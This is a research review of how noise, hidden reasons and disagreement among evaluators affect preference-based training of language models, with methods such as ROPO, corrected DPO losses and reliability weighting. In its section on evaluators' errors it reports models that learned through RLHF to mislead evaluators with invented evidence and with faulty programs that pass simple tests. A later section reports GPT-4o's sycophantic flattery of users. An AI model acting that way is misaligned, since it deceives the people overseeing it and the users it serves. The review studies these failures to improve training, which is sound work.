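Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how noise affects training. Real preferences have no known correct answers, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained one such model, with 11 billion parameters, on human preference labels for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations.

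They then fine-tuned a much smaller language model, T5-Large, on each task. It generated eight responses to every prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A simulated evaluator labelled the pairs according to the gold rewards, with a chosen type and rate of noise, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on the labelled pairs. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained model's response higher than one from the same model before DPO.

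Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training was still worthwhile at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, so training had made the model worse. At the same noise rate, the three types of noise did similar harm.

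Later papers usually quote only the steep part of the curve. Liang et al. and Xu et al. both write that a 10% increase in noise can cut performance by 30%, without adding that this happened only at very high noise rates. A developer whose flip rate rises from 10% to 20% should expect a much smaller loss.

The experiment measures how well DPO recovers a known target from noisy labels, but it can't show whether the original human labels were any good. The gold reward model was trained on those labels, so if evaluators preferred long or confident answers, it would favor them too, and the win rate would rise as answers became longer or more confident. Every comparison also has exactly one right answer, so no simulated evaluator can hold a legitimate minority view. Gao and colleagues tested only DPO on T5 models, with one type of noise at a time. They expected other methods and models to behave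 similarly but left testing this for later work.

### Dropping or discounting doubtful labels

An obvious remedy is to remove the labels most likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate confidence in the winner of each pair, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs whose rewards differ by at least 1.39. This removed more than half the data, but performance improved consistently when the noise was concentrated in close pairs. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which are as common among pairs with a clear winner as among close ones. Very high thresholds hurt performance under every type of noise because too little data remained.

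Gao and colleagues describe the confidence formula as using the gold rewards, which no developer has, so the filter had an unrealistic advantage. They also tried two general ways of stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help, and more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, significantly worsened performance.

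*ROPO* tries to remove wrong labels without a separate reward model. It alternates between training on the data and dropping the pairs with the highest loss, which are those whose labels the language model assigns the lowest probability. Liang and colleagues show that this is difficult with plain DPO. If 30% of labels are flipped and people would choose the better response only 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values before a flipped label is sure to have a higher loss than a correct one. *ROPO* therefore uses a different loss, which reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a very low probability. Liang and colleagues report that artificially flipping 40% of labels lowered the win rate by at most 4%.

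A gentler option is to keep every pair but give the surprising ones less weight. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, distinguish poor-quality responses, which DPO can partly cope with through the strength of its KL penalty, from pairs with the wrong winner, for which adjusting the penalty isn't enough. Their method weights each pair in proportion to

p^(1/β′)

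where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded winner and β′ is a setting. If β′ = 1, a label with p = 0.9 counts three times as much as one with p = 0.3. If β′ = 0.5, it counts nine times as much. The developer doesn't have to know the flip rate.

Both methods treat a label's low probability under the model as a sign of error. This makes sense for misclicks, but a label can also be improbable because the evaluator has a taste that is rare in the data or noticed a mistake that most others missed.

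### Changing the loss

Other remedies keep all the labels and change what the model learns from them. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats every label as partly uncertain. If L(A) is the ordinary loss for a label that chose A and L(B) is the loss if it had chosen B, the smoothed loss for a label that chose A is

(1 − e) × L(A) + e × L(B)

With e = 0.2, the recorded winner gets a weight of 0.8 and the loser 0.2. This stops the model from becoming extremely sure about a pair with only one label, because the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.39. But smoothing doesn't correct for flipped labels. In the earlier example, flips had already reduced a true 90% preference to 74%, and smoothing lowers it further, to 64%.

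Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the expected effect of the flips. Their corrected loss is

((1 − e) × L(A) − e × L(B)) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, the two terms have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. Since 74% of the labels chose A and 26% chose B, the correction gives A a total weight of 1.33 × 0.74 − 0.33 × 0.26 = 0.90, which was A's share before any labels flipped.

The correction gives the right answer on average, but training on noisy labels still requires more data. In a simplified setting, Chowdhury and colleagues show that training with labels flipped at rate e needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training with clean ones for the same guarantee.

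| Flip rate | Repeat rate it implies | Labels needed, compared with clean data | Weights in the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times | 1.13 and −0.13 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times | 1.33 and −0.33 |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times | 1.75 and −0.75 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times | 3 and −2 |
| 45% | 50.5% | 100 times | 5.5 and −4.5 |

Raising the noise rate from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed, while raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples it. This fits the curve that Gao and colleagues found.

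Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by flipping 40% of the labels in 10,000 pairs and training GPT-2 Large on them to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as DPO on clean labels. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

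The correction depends on e, which the theory assumes is known. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by testing different values on held-out data. But labels split 74/26 could come from a true 90/10 preference with 20% flips, or from a true 74/26 preference with none, and a developer with one label per pair can't tell which. If there are no flips and the developer assumes 20%, the correction turns a true 74/26 preference into 90/10.

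Xu and colleagues try to learn the flip rate for each pair with a small error model. Their method gives the error model and the language model some initial training, then alternates between improving the two. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence. Above 50%, the method can train the language model toward the response that the evaluator rejected. This corrects the label if the evaluator made a mistake, but it reverses a real preference if the error model's estimate is wrong.

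### Estimating who is reliable

Developers who know which evaluator gave each label can estimate each evaluator's reliability. *RE-PO*, from Cao and colleagues, adapts Dawid and Skene's 1979 idea for combining the judgments of fallible observers. It assumes that every pair has one noise-free preference and that evaluator k reports it with probability η, the evaluator's reliability. It then repeats the following steps.

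1. For each label, calculate the probability w that it is correct:

   w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

   where p is the language model's current probability for the recorded winner.
2. Train the language model with weight w on the recorded preference and 1 − w on the opposite one.
3. Set each evaluator's reliability to the average w of her labels.

Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a probability of only 0.3. If the label comes from an evaluator with a reliability of 0.8, w is 0.63, and training still leans toward her choice. If her reliability is 0.6, w is 0.39 and training leans against it. (In practice, Cao and colleagues update reliability gradually after each small batch of labels.)

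The estimates of evaluators' reliability provably converge to the true values if the language model already predicts the noise-free preferences perfectly. The estimates also stayed close to the correct values in tests that used less ideal models, treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and flipped some of them.

The following results compare several remedies with plain DPO. The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

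| Test | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues: film reviews, 40% random flips, average reward | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | (the corrected loss) |
| Xu and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, 40% flips that depend on the pair, accuracy on clean labels | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Cao and colleagues: Mistral-7B, no added flips, win rate | 28.5% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 35.5% |
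| Cao and colleagues: Llama-3-8B, no added flips, win rate | 40.8% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 44.1% |
| Cao and colleagues: Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, win rate | 36.7% | not reported | not reported | 41.1% |

The corrected loss did best where the flips were random, as its theory assumes, but it did slightly worse than plain DPO in the tests by Xu and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues' method did best where the flips followed a pattern based on features like those it uses, although they deliberately gave its error model only the length features. In each study, the researchers tested their own new method. A developer who doesn't know what kind of noise a dataset contains can't use these results to choose between the methods.

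The tests without added flips are closer to ordinary practice, but the first two treated all labels as coming from one evaluator because the datasets didn't identify who gave each label. The seven-point gain on Mistral-7B came from setting the initial reliability to 0.9. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the gain was between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Cao and colleagues report all four results and use the best one in their main comparison.

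MultiPref is the most relevant test, since it identifies all 227 evaluators. The method rated most of them highly reliable and gave noticeably less weight to the rest. But Zhang and colleagues traced many disagreements in this dataset to length, format and other matters of taste. If most evaluators like detailed answers and one consistently likes short ones, the model will learn the majority taste, assign her labels a low probability and lower her estimated reliability. Her later labels then count for less, so the model learns even less of her taste. The win rates are based on a language model's judgments, so they don't show whether people like her were better or worse off.

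Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), estimate each evaluator's reliability, infer a single true preference from conflicting labels, and give more weight to pairs on which evaluators agree. They report better results than widely used RLHF methods. They apply the method even to controversial and subjective topics, where they acknowledge that people may have different standards. On those topics, an evaluator rated as reliable may only be one whose judgments are close to the majority's.

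### Does noise average out?

Individual labeling mistakes cancel out with enough labels if they are independent and equally likely in either direction. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of error, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of nine 98% of the time. Each pair doesn't need several labels, because a reward model can also learn from many similar pairs. In the simulation with 33.6% noisy labels, rewards improved with more comparisons along much the same curve as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests that more labels may be needed before the noise averages out.

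Taking a majority vote makes a shared bias worse. Suppose 60% of evaluators find a false answer more convincing than a true one. A majority vote among nine evaluators will be wrong 73% of the time, and one among 101 will be wrong 98% of the time. More labels also wouldn't remove a shift caused by wording, such as the one in Ghafouri and colleagues' question about a nuclear reactor.

Human labels can contradict a known reward more often than they match it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the programmed reward in simulated tasks where a robot hand handles a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, which the paper calls exceptionally noisy. But random flips can't push the expected rate above 50%. Unless the samples were small enough for chance to explain the result, people were probably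 judging something other than the programmed reward, such as how smoothly the hand moved, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

Stable differences in preference aren't errors, so collecting more labels won't average them out. If evaluators have fixed tastes about the ankle advice, more labels will only confirm the 60/40 split. If a developer mistakes the minority's labels for noise, the correction can remove their preference from the training signal. With the flip rate of 0.40 that the formula gave for these evaluators, the corrected loss gives the brisk answer a share of (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 100%.

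Estimating the flip rate from repeated answers avoids this. These evaluators always repeat their choices, so their flip rate is zero and the loss keeps the 60/40 split. When each person wavers instead, the 52% repeat rate gives a flip rate of 0.40, and the corrected loss again gives the brisk answer 100%. That is reasonable if the brisk answer is better and the wavering is error, but if people have only a weak preference, the correction exaggerates it.

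## What a preference label does not say about reasons and errors

If every evaluator gave the same answer each time she saw a pair, the noise would be gone, but each label would still record only which response she chose. The developer wouldn't know why she chose it or whether it contained a mistake.

### One bit per comparison

Information theory puts a number on how small it is. If a developer expects an evaluator to choose A with probability p, the average information in her label, in bits, is

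H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A label comparing responses A and B gives at most 1 bit of information, when each is equally likely to win. If the developer already expects A to win 90% of the time, the label adds 0.47 bits on average. Random mistakes reduce this information further. If they flip 20% of labels, a label gives at most 0.28 bits about the choice the evaluator would have made without mistakes.

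A binary preference label carries at most one bit, which is often too little to locate an error. If one of a response's 16 sentences is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, identifying it takes log₂(16) = 4 bits. An evaluator who marks the sentence provides all four at once. Four well-chosen yes/no questions would also identify it, but "which response is better?" isn't about any particular sentence.

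For example, a user asks how many days there are from 1 March to 1 May. The correct answer is 61. Response A gives 60, with neat working that counts March as 30 days. Response B gives 62 without working. An evaluator slightly prefers A because of its neat working. Her label does not show why she preferred A, how strongly she preferred it, where A went wrong, or that both answers are wrong. She would have given the same label if A had been correct.

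Bradley–Terry rewards are only relative, so they can't show whether both responses in a pair are bad. When Yeh and colleagues let a new panel reject both responses, the panel did so for a quarter of the pairs. A preference label also doesn't show where a response goes wrong, and this affects training. If a response with one false sentence earns a high reward, reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including the false sentence.

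Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe comparisons as easy to collect but low in information, and note that they leave out both the degree of a preference and the reasons behind it. The degree is the easier of the two to put back. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that the usual loss treats each recorded winner as certain to win. For a pair with one label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows toward infinity, even if the evaluator found the responses almost equal. They replaced that certainty with a target probability that depends on how far apart the two responses are:

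target probability = σ(γ × difference in quality)

where γ sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference.

The differences in quality came from GPT-4's ratings in one dataset and from Reddit users' votes in another. On the Reddit data, ordinary DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MT-bench from 6.84 to 6.49 out of 10, while training with the differences raised it to 7.23. On the GPT-4 data, the improvement over DPO was much smaller, from 7.40 to 7.53. GPT-4 also graded MT-bench, so the scores aren't human judgments. They still suggest that developers lose useful information when they give a strong and a slight preference the same label, though knowing the strength of a preference doesn't reveal the reason for it.

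### When the longer answer is also the better one

An evaluator's reasons are hard to recover from labels because good qualities tend to occur together. In a set of 100 pairs where one response is more accurate than the other, the more accurate response might also be longer in 80. An evaluator who always chooses the more accurate response and one who always chooses the longer response would label those 80 pairs identically, so only the other 20 could be used to distinguish the two rules.

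A reward model that only counted words would predict 80% of the first evaluator's labels, which is higher than the rate at which two people agreed in most of the studies described earlier. High accuracy in predicting new labels of the same kind therefore doesn't show that a reward model has learned to recognise accurate responses.

Most evaluators presumably care about both accuracy and length. Let a be the extra reward a response gets for being more accurate and l the extra reward for being longer. In the 80 pairs where one response is both more accurate and longer, the reward gap is a + l. In the 20 where the more accurate response is shorter, it leads by a − l. If evaluators choose the response with both advantages 90% of the time, a + l must be 2.20, but the separate values of a and l depend on which responses evaluators choose in the other 20 pairs.

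| Share choosing the accurate response when it is shorter | Reward for accuracy (a) | Reward for length (l) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 1.30 |

With one label on each of the 20 conflicting pairs, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell which quality counts for more. Extra labels on the other 80 pairs wouldn't help, because they would only improve the estimate of the sum of a and l.

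The ambiguity does little harm while the reward model scores responses like those in the dataset. But reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, and a language model can learn to write longer responses far more easily than more accurate ones.

### Length bias in trained models

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that rewards rose largely because responses got longer. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The paper identifies reward models as the main source of the problem because they easily pick up length biases in preference data. The result also casts doubt on the tests of quality, since rewarding length alone shouldn't produce most of the measured gains.

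Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 responses scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), ten widely used reward models scored detailed, original and concise versions of GPT-4's responses, and the scores fell as the responses got shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight tilt in the labels toward longer responses.

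The preference for longer responses isn't universal. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in average length between preferred and rejected responses. AI judges vary too. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested such judges in several languages, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less.

Length should sometimes count, so the link between length and reward is not entirely bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often want thorough explanations with supporting evidence, and that some users explicitly ask for more detail. Removing the link can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two ways of weakening it. Both made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall, and more than doubled their failures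 on prompts where evaluators had favoured the longer response.

A fairer test keeps correctness fixed while length varies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths questions, whose answers can be one line or several hundred words long and equally correct. The paper counts a preference for longer answers as a bias only if verbosity alone leads a reward model to favour a wrong answer. This works because the researchers know the right answers from a source other than the preference labels.

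### Overall ratings and ten kinds of error

Length is easy to count, but a factual error has to be found. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, set out to learn which errors people's overall judgments take into account. They listed ten:

- harmful or offensive content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting beyond a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
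- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the required format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The study collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each type of error as present or absent. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Separating the groups mattered because people who had just checked for errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely.

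The researchers then used Lasso regression, which estimates how much each error lowers the overall rating and sets the weakest effects to zero. Six of the ten errors had an effect. Refusal lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less. Harmful content was among the four errors with no effect, but those four were the rarest, so we shouldn't conclude that people don't mind harmful answers.

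Factual errors may have a small weight because people care less about false statements than about refusals, or because the raters didn't notice the errors. The crowdworkers looking for errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but those giving overall ratings were not. The error marks were also least reliable for facts, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, and unreliable marks tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. The study therefore shows that an overall rating is a poor guide to whether a text is accurate, but not that the raters were indifferent to accuracy.

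Asking people about specific errors didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rated these mismatched responses below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, and rightly marked them as irrelevant. But they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although a response contains the same facts whichever request it is shown with. The researchers suspect that people formed a bad first impression and then found errors to match it.

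### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed how responses sounded by adding hidden instructions to be cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. They generated 1,500 outputs from five models. Separate groups of crowdworkers again marked errors and rated quality, and a third group confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. Since tone might also affect how many errors a model makes, the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, leaving out those marked as refusals.

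| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found too few errors in all five groups of responses, with a shortfall of 5 percentage points for cautious responses and 22 for assertive ones. They rated the assertive responses the most accurate, although these were among the least accurate by the researchers' count.

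The figures rest on only about 50 to 60 responses per instruction, so the 17-point difference between the two shortfalls has a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers also marked the responses themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they describe their marks as useful estimates rather than unbiased ones. These results support the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

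Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings (0.68). People may reward a confident tone, or better responses may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive and found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary. Their main comparison was with Command, a different model that Cohere had also tuned on preference scores, so many things besides RLHF could explain the difference.

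The study's overall judgments were all ratings from 1 to 5, not choices between two responses. Bansal and colleagues found that the two formats often produce different winners, so the exact weights may not apply to preference labels. False statements are probably still hard to spot when comparing responses, because an evaluator has to check the facts in either format.

### Evaluators' errors before and after RLHF

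Training a model on evaluators' approval might teach it to make the kinds of mistakes they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

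After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46% on programs. On the passages, it rose from 41% to 48% with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, and from 43% to 59% with one trained on judgments of similar answers. Since each passage question had two possible answers, the 59% error rate was worse than chance. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators usually ran.

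The time limits probably made this worse, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. The models were also small, and for the programming task the researchers used two simple tests to simulate human approval during training. But preference labels often come from people who can't check everything, and in this experiment evaluators' approval was no longer good evidence that the model had improved.

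### How evaluators read before they choose

A label also doesn't record how much of each response the evaluator read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues measured this by blurring the text so that people had to move the mouse over it to read it. Three hundred participants each judged ten pairs, giving three judgments for each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

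Participants rarely skipped the start of a response but often skipped words near the end, especially in the response they rejected. They skipped about 22 words in rejected responses and 16 in chosen ones. De Langis and colleagues infer that people often decide partway through. A mistake in the final paragraph, or a late correction in a clumsy answer, may therefore have little influence on the label.

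In 54% of judgments, participants returned to something they had already read. They went back to the response they eventually chose 38% of the time and to the rejected one 25% of the time. The researchers suggest that people would rather confirm the quality of their choice than check the alternative for faults. Alternatively, going back to a response may make people like it more, and the mouse-tracking data can't show whether the preference or the rereading came first.

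Skipping text didn't make participants disagree more. Those who agreed on a pair had covered 58% of its words, and those who disagreed had covered 57%. Nobody comes near 100%, because readers pass quickly over words like "the". Participants who disagreed read slightly more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which looks more like indecision than carelessness. But agreement doesn't show that participants had read enough, since tired evaluators can also agree by all picking the longer report.

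Some participants in a pilot complained that the mouse slowed them down, and people who find reading laborious may skip more than usual. The study also had no independent record of which responses contained errors, so it can't show how many mistakes went unread. It does show that two identical labels can come from very different amounts of reading.

### User approval and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

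Like a preference label, a thumbs-up does not record the user's reason for giving it. She may have clicked it because the answer solved her problem or because it told her that her business plan was brilliant. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that its combined changes to GPT‑4o had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

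The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

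The case is limited evidence about pairwise labels. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The release combined several changes, including one to how ChatGPT used memories of past conversations, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the thumbs-up signal. It also didn't say what its main reward signal was. If that signal came partly from evaluators' comparisons, pairwise labels were helping to limit flattery. The release does show that a company can collect approval from real users and see it rise without learning from it what they are approving of.

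### AI judges and corrected answers

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, prefers responses that fix a known problem. An AI judge might do better than a human rater because it doesn't get tired or skip the last paragraph.

Researchers took good responses to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly capable model, insert an error of each of four kinds, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. A model then revised each faulty response twice, once with feedback explaining the problem and once without. The researchers also used 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about a response. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B made the revisions.

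Models fixed more errors with feedback in every case. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the inserted errors with feedback and 86% without it. On the real complaints, feedback raised its rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen3-8B's from 26% to 53%. But when the judge compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions for the inserted errors, it preferred the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties.

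Preferring the revision made without feedback could be reasonable when both revisions fix the error and that one is better written. So Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had solved the problem and the other had not.

| Problem and revising model | Cases | Judge preferred the revision that solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
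| Inserted error, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

The judge did well only on errors that a small model couldn't fix, which were presumably easy for a much stronger model to see. The researchers found other signs that models struggle to recognise corrections they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on problems it had fixed without help and 72% of the time on problems where it had needed feedback.

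The judge chose the original response over the faulty copy at least 96% of the time when it compared the two, which differed in little except the error, so it could often detect these errors. Two independent revisions differ in many other ways, and revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance. The judge also seemed able to tell whether an error was gone when the researchers asked about that specific error, since its verdicts matched a human check well (kappa 0.81). When it was asked which response was better overall, other differences could determine its choice.

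The results for real complaints are less secure because the verdicts on whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with the human check (kappa 0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore not be mistakes. The pairwise comparisons were also too hard for the human annotators, who had trouble tracking small details across long responses on unfamiliar subjects, so replacing the judge with ordinary evaluators might not have helped.

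### Can many labels reveal what one cannot?

Defenders of preference data can reply that a reward model learns from thousands of labels, and that patterns across them show what people care about even though a single label can't. In the earlier example, 10,000 pairs would include 2,000 in which accuracy and length conflict. The margin of error on a 60% result would shrink from 21 percentage points to about 2, which is small enough to separate the effects of accuracy and length.

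Researchers have learned a good deal by pooling labels, which can reveal patterns that no single label would. The evidence on length bias comes from this method. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which agreement with the user's existing beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people would prefer. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used AI-generated labels, with the language model Gemma choosing between responses by following Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The researchers then estimated how much each of a list of named behaviours contributed to Gemma's choices. They found that sycophancy counted in a response's favour, although the constitution discourages it.

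In each of these cases, though, somebody had to think of the feature and measure it separately. Length is easy to measure, but someone has to check the facts in all 10,000 pairs to find the 2,000 in which the more accurate response is shorter, because the labels don't show which response is more accurate. A feature that nobody listed can still shape the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one known bias can redirect training toward others, so a developer who removes the reward for length may get a model that uses some other shortcut to earn reward.

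Pooling labels also works only for features that recur across pairs. Length, tone and flattery appear in thousands of pairs, so their effects add up, but a wrong date for a particular treaty may appear in only one. If the evaluator missed the error, no other label will reveal it. If she noticed it and chose the other response for that reason, training has little chance of isolating the error from the many other differences between the two responses.

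Even for a recurring feature, a pooled estimate can't separate people who didn't notice an error from people who noticed and didn't mind. The first group needs more time or better tools, while the second has a preference that the developer may want to respect. As with majority votes, more labels don't help if most people miss the same errors. Hosking and colleagues had thousands of judgments from crowdworkers, who found the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, but the researchers' own check of 300 outputs suggested that those responses were among those with the most errors.

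## Pooling many evaluators into one score

Even if every evaluator reads both responses carefully, makes no mistakes and would give the same answer again, people want different things, and the developer has to fit one reward to all their labels. The labels show what share of evaluators prefers each response. Turning those shares into one score also requires a rule for how much each evaluator's preferences count, and standard training applies such a rule even if the developer hasn't thought about it.

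### Small gains for many, large gains for a few

Suppose 60% of users get 1 more unit of benefit from response A than from response B, and the other 40% get 10 more units from B than from A. If each user chooses the response that benefits them more, A gets 60% of the labels and the higher reward. But averaged over all users, the gain is 0.6 units from A (0.6 × 1) and 4 units from B (0.4 × 10).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford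 college.

Comparing 0.6 with 4 assumes that a unit of benefit means the same thing for everyone, which many economists dispute. A person's choices show that she prefers B to A, but not that she gains more from B than somebody else loses, since she would make the same choices if all her gains were ten times as large. Almost everyone would make the comparison for the Pell Grant, where one side risks missing college and the other skips a paragraph. It is much harder to say whether people who like a brisk tone gain more than people who like a cautious one.

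Even if it is valid to compare the strength of different people's preferences, pairwise labels alone don't provide enough information to do so. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two cases in which A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average value is −1. The labels split 50/50 in both cases. Any method that uses only the labels must therefore rank A and B the same way both times, and at least one of those rankings will not match the average values.

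How often a person wavers between two responses does give some information about the strength of their preference. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gains as rewards, users who gain 1 unit from A would choose it only 73% of the time. In the 60/40 example, A's share of the labels would then fall to 44%, and B would win. But if 70% of users gained 1 unit from A and 30% gained 10 from B, A would still win with 51% of the labels, even though the total gain from B would be more than four times the total gain from A. Under the formula, a person who never wavers also counts as having more at stake than one who does, which needn't be true.

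### Majorities that form a circle

Suppose evaluators fall into three equal groups. The first ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of evaluators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever response the model gives, two-thirds of evaluators would have preferred one of the others.

As with the three answers about the failed driving test, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a 50/50 split for every pair when the real split is 67/33. Even with more labels, its average loss stays at 0.693, while a model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.637. Because the rewards are equal, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves the relative frequencies of the three responses as they were in the reference model.

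Pairwise labels from anonymous evaluators also don't show which preferences go together, such as whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. One person's ranking of all three responses does show this. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that preferences over three responses are necessary when developers can't observe how evaluators differ.

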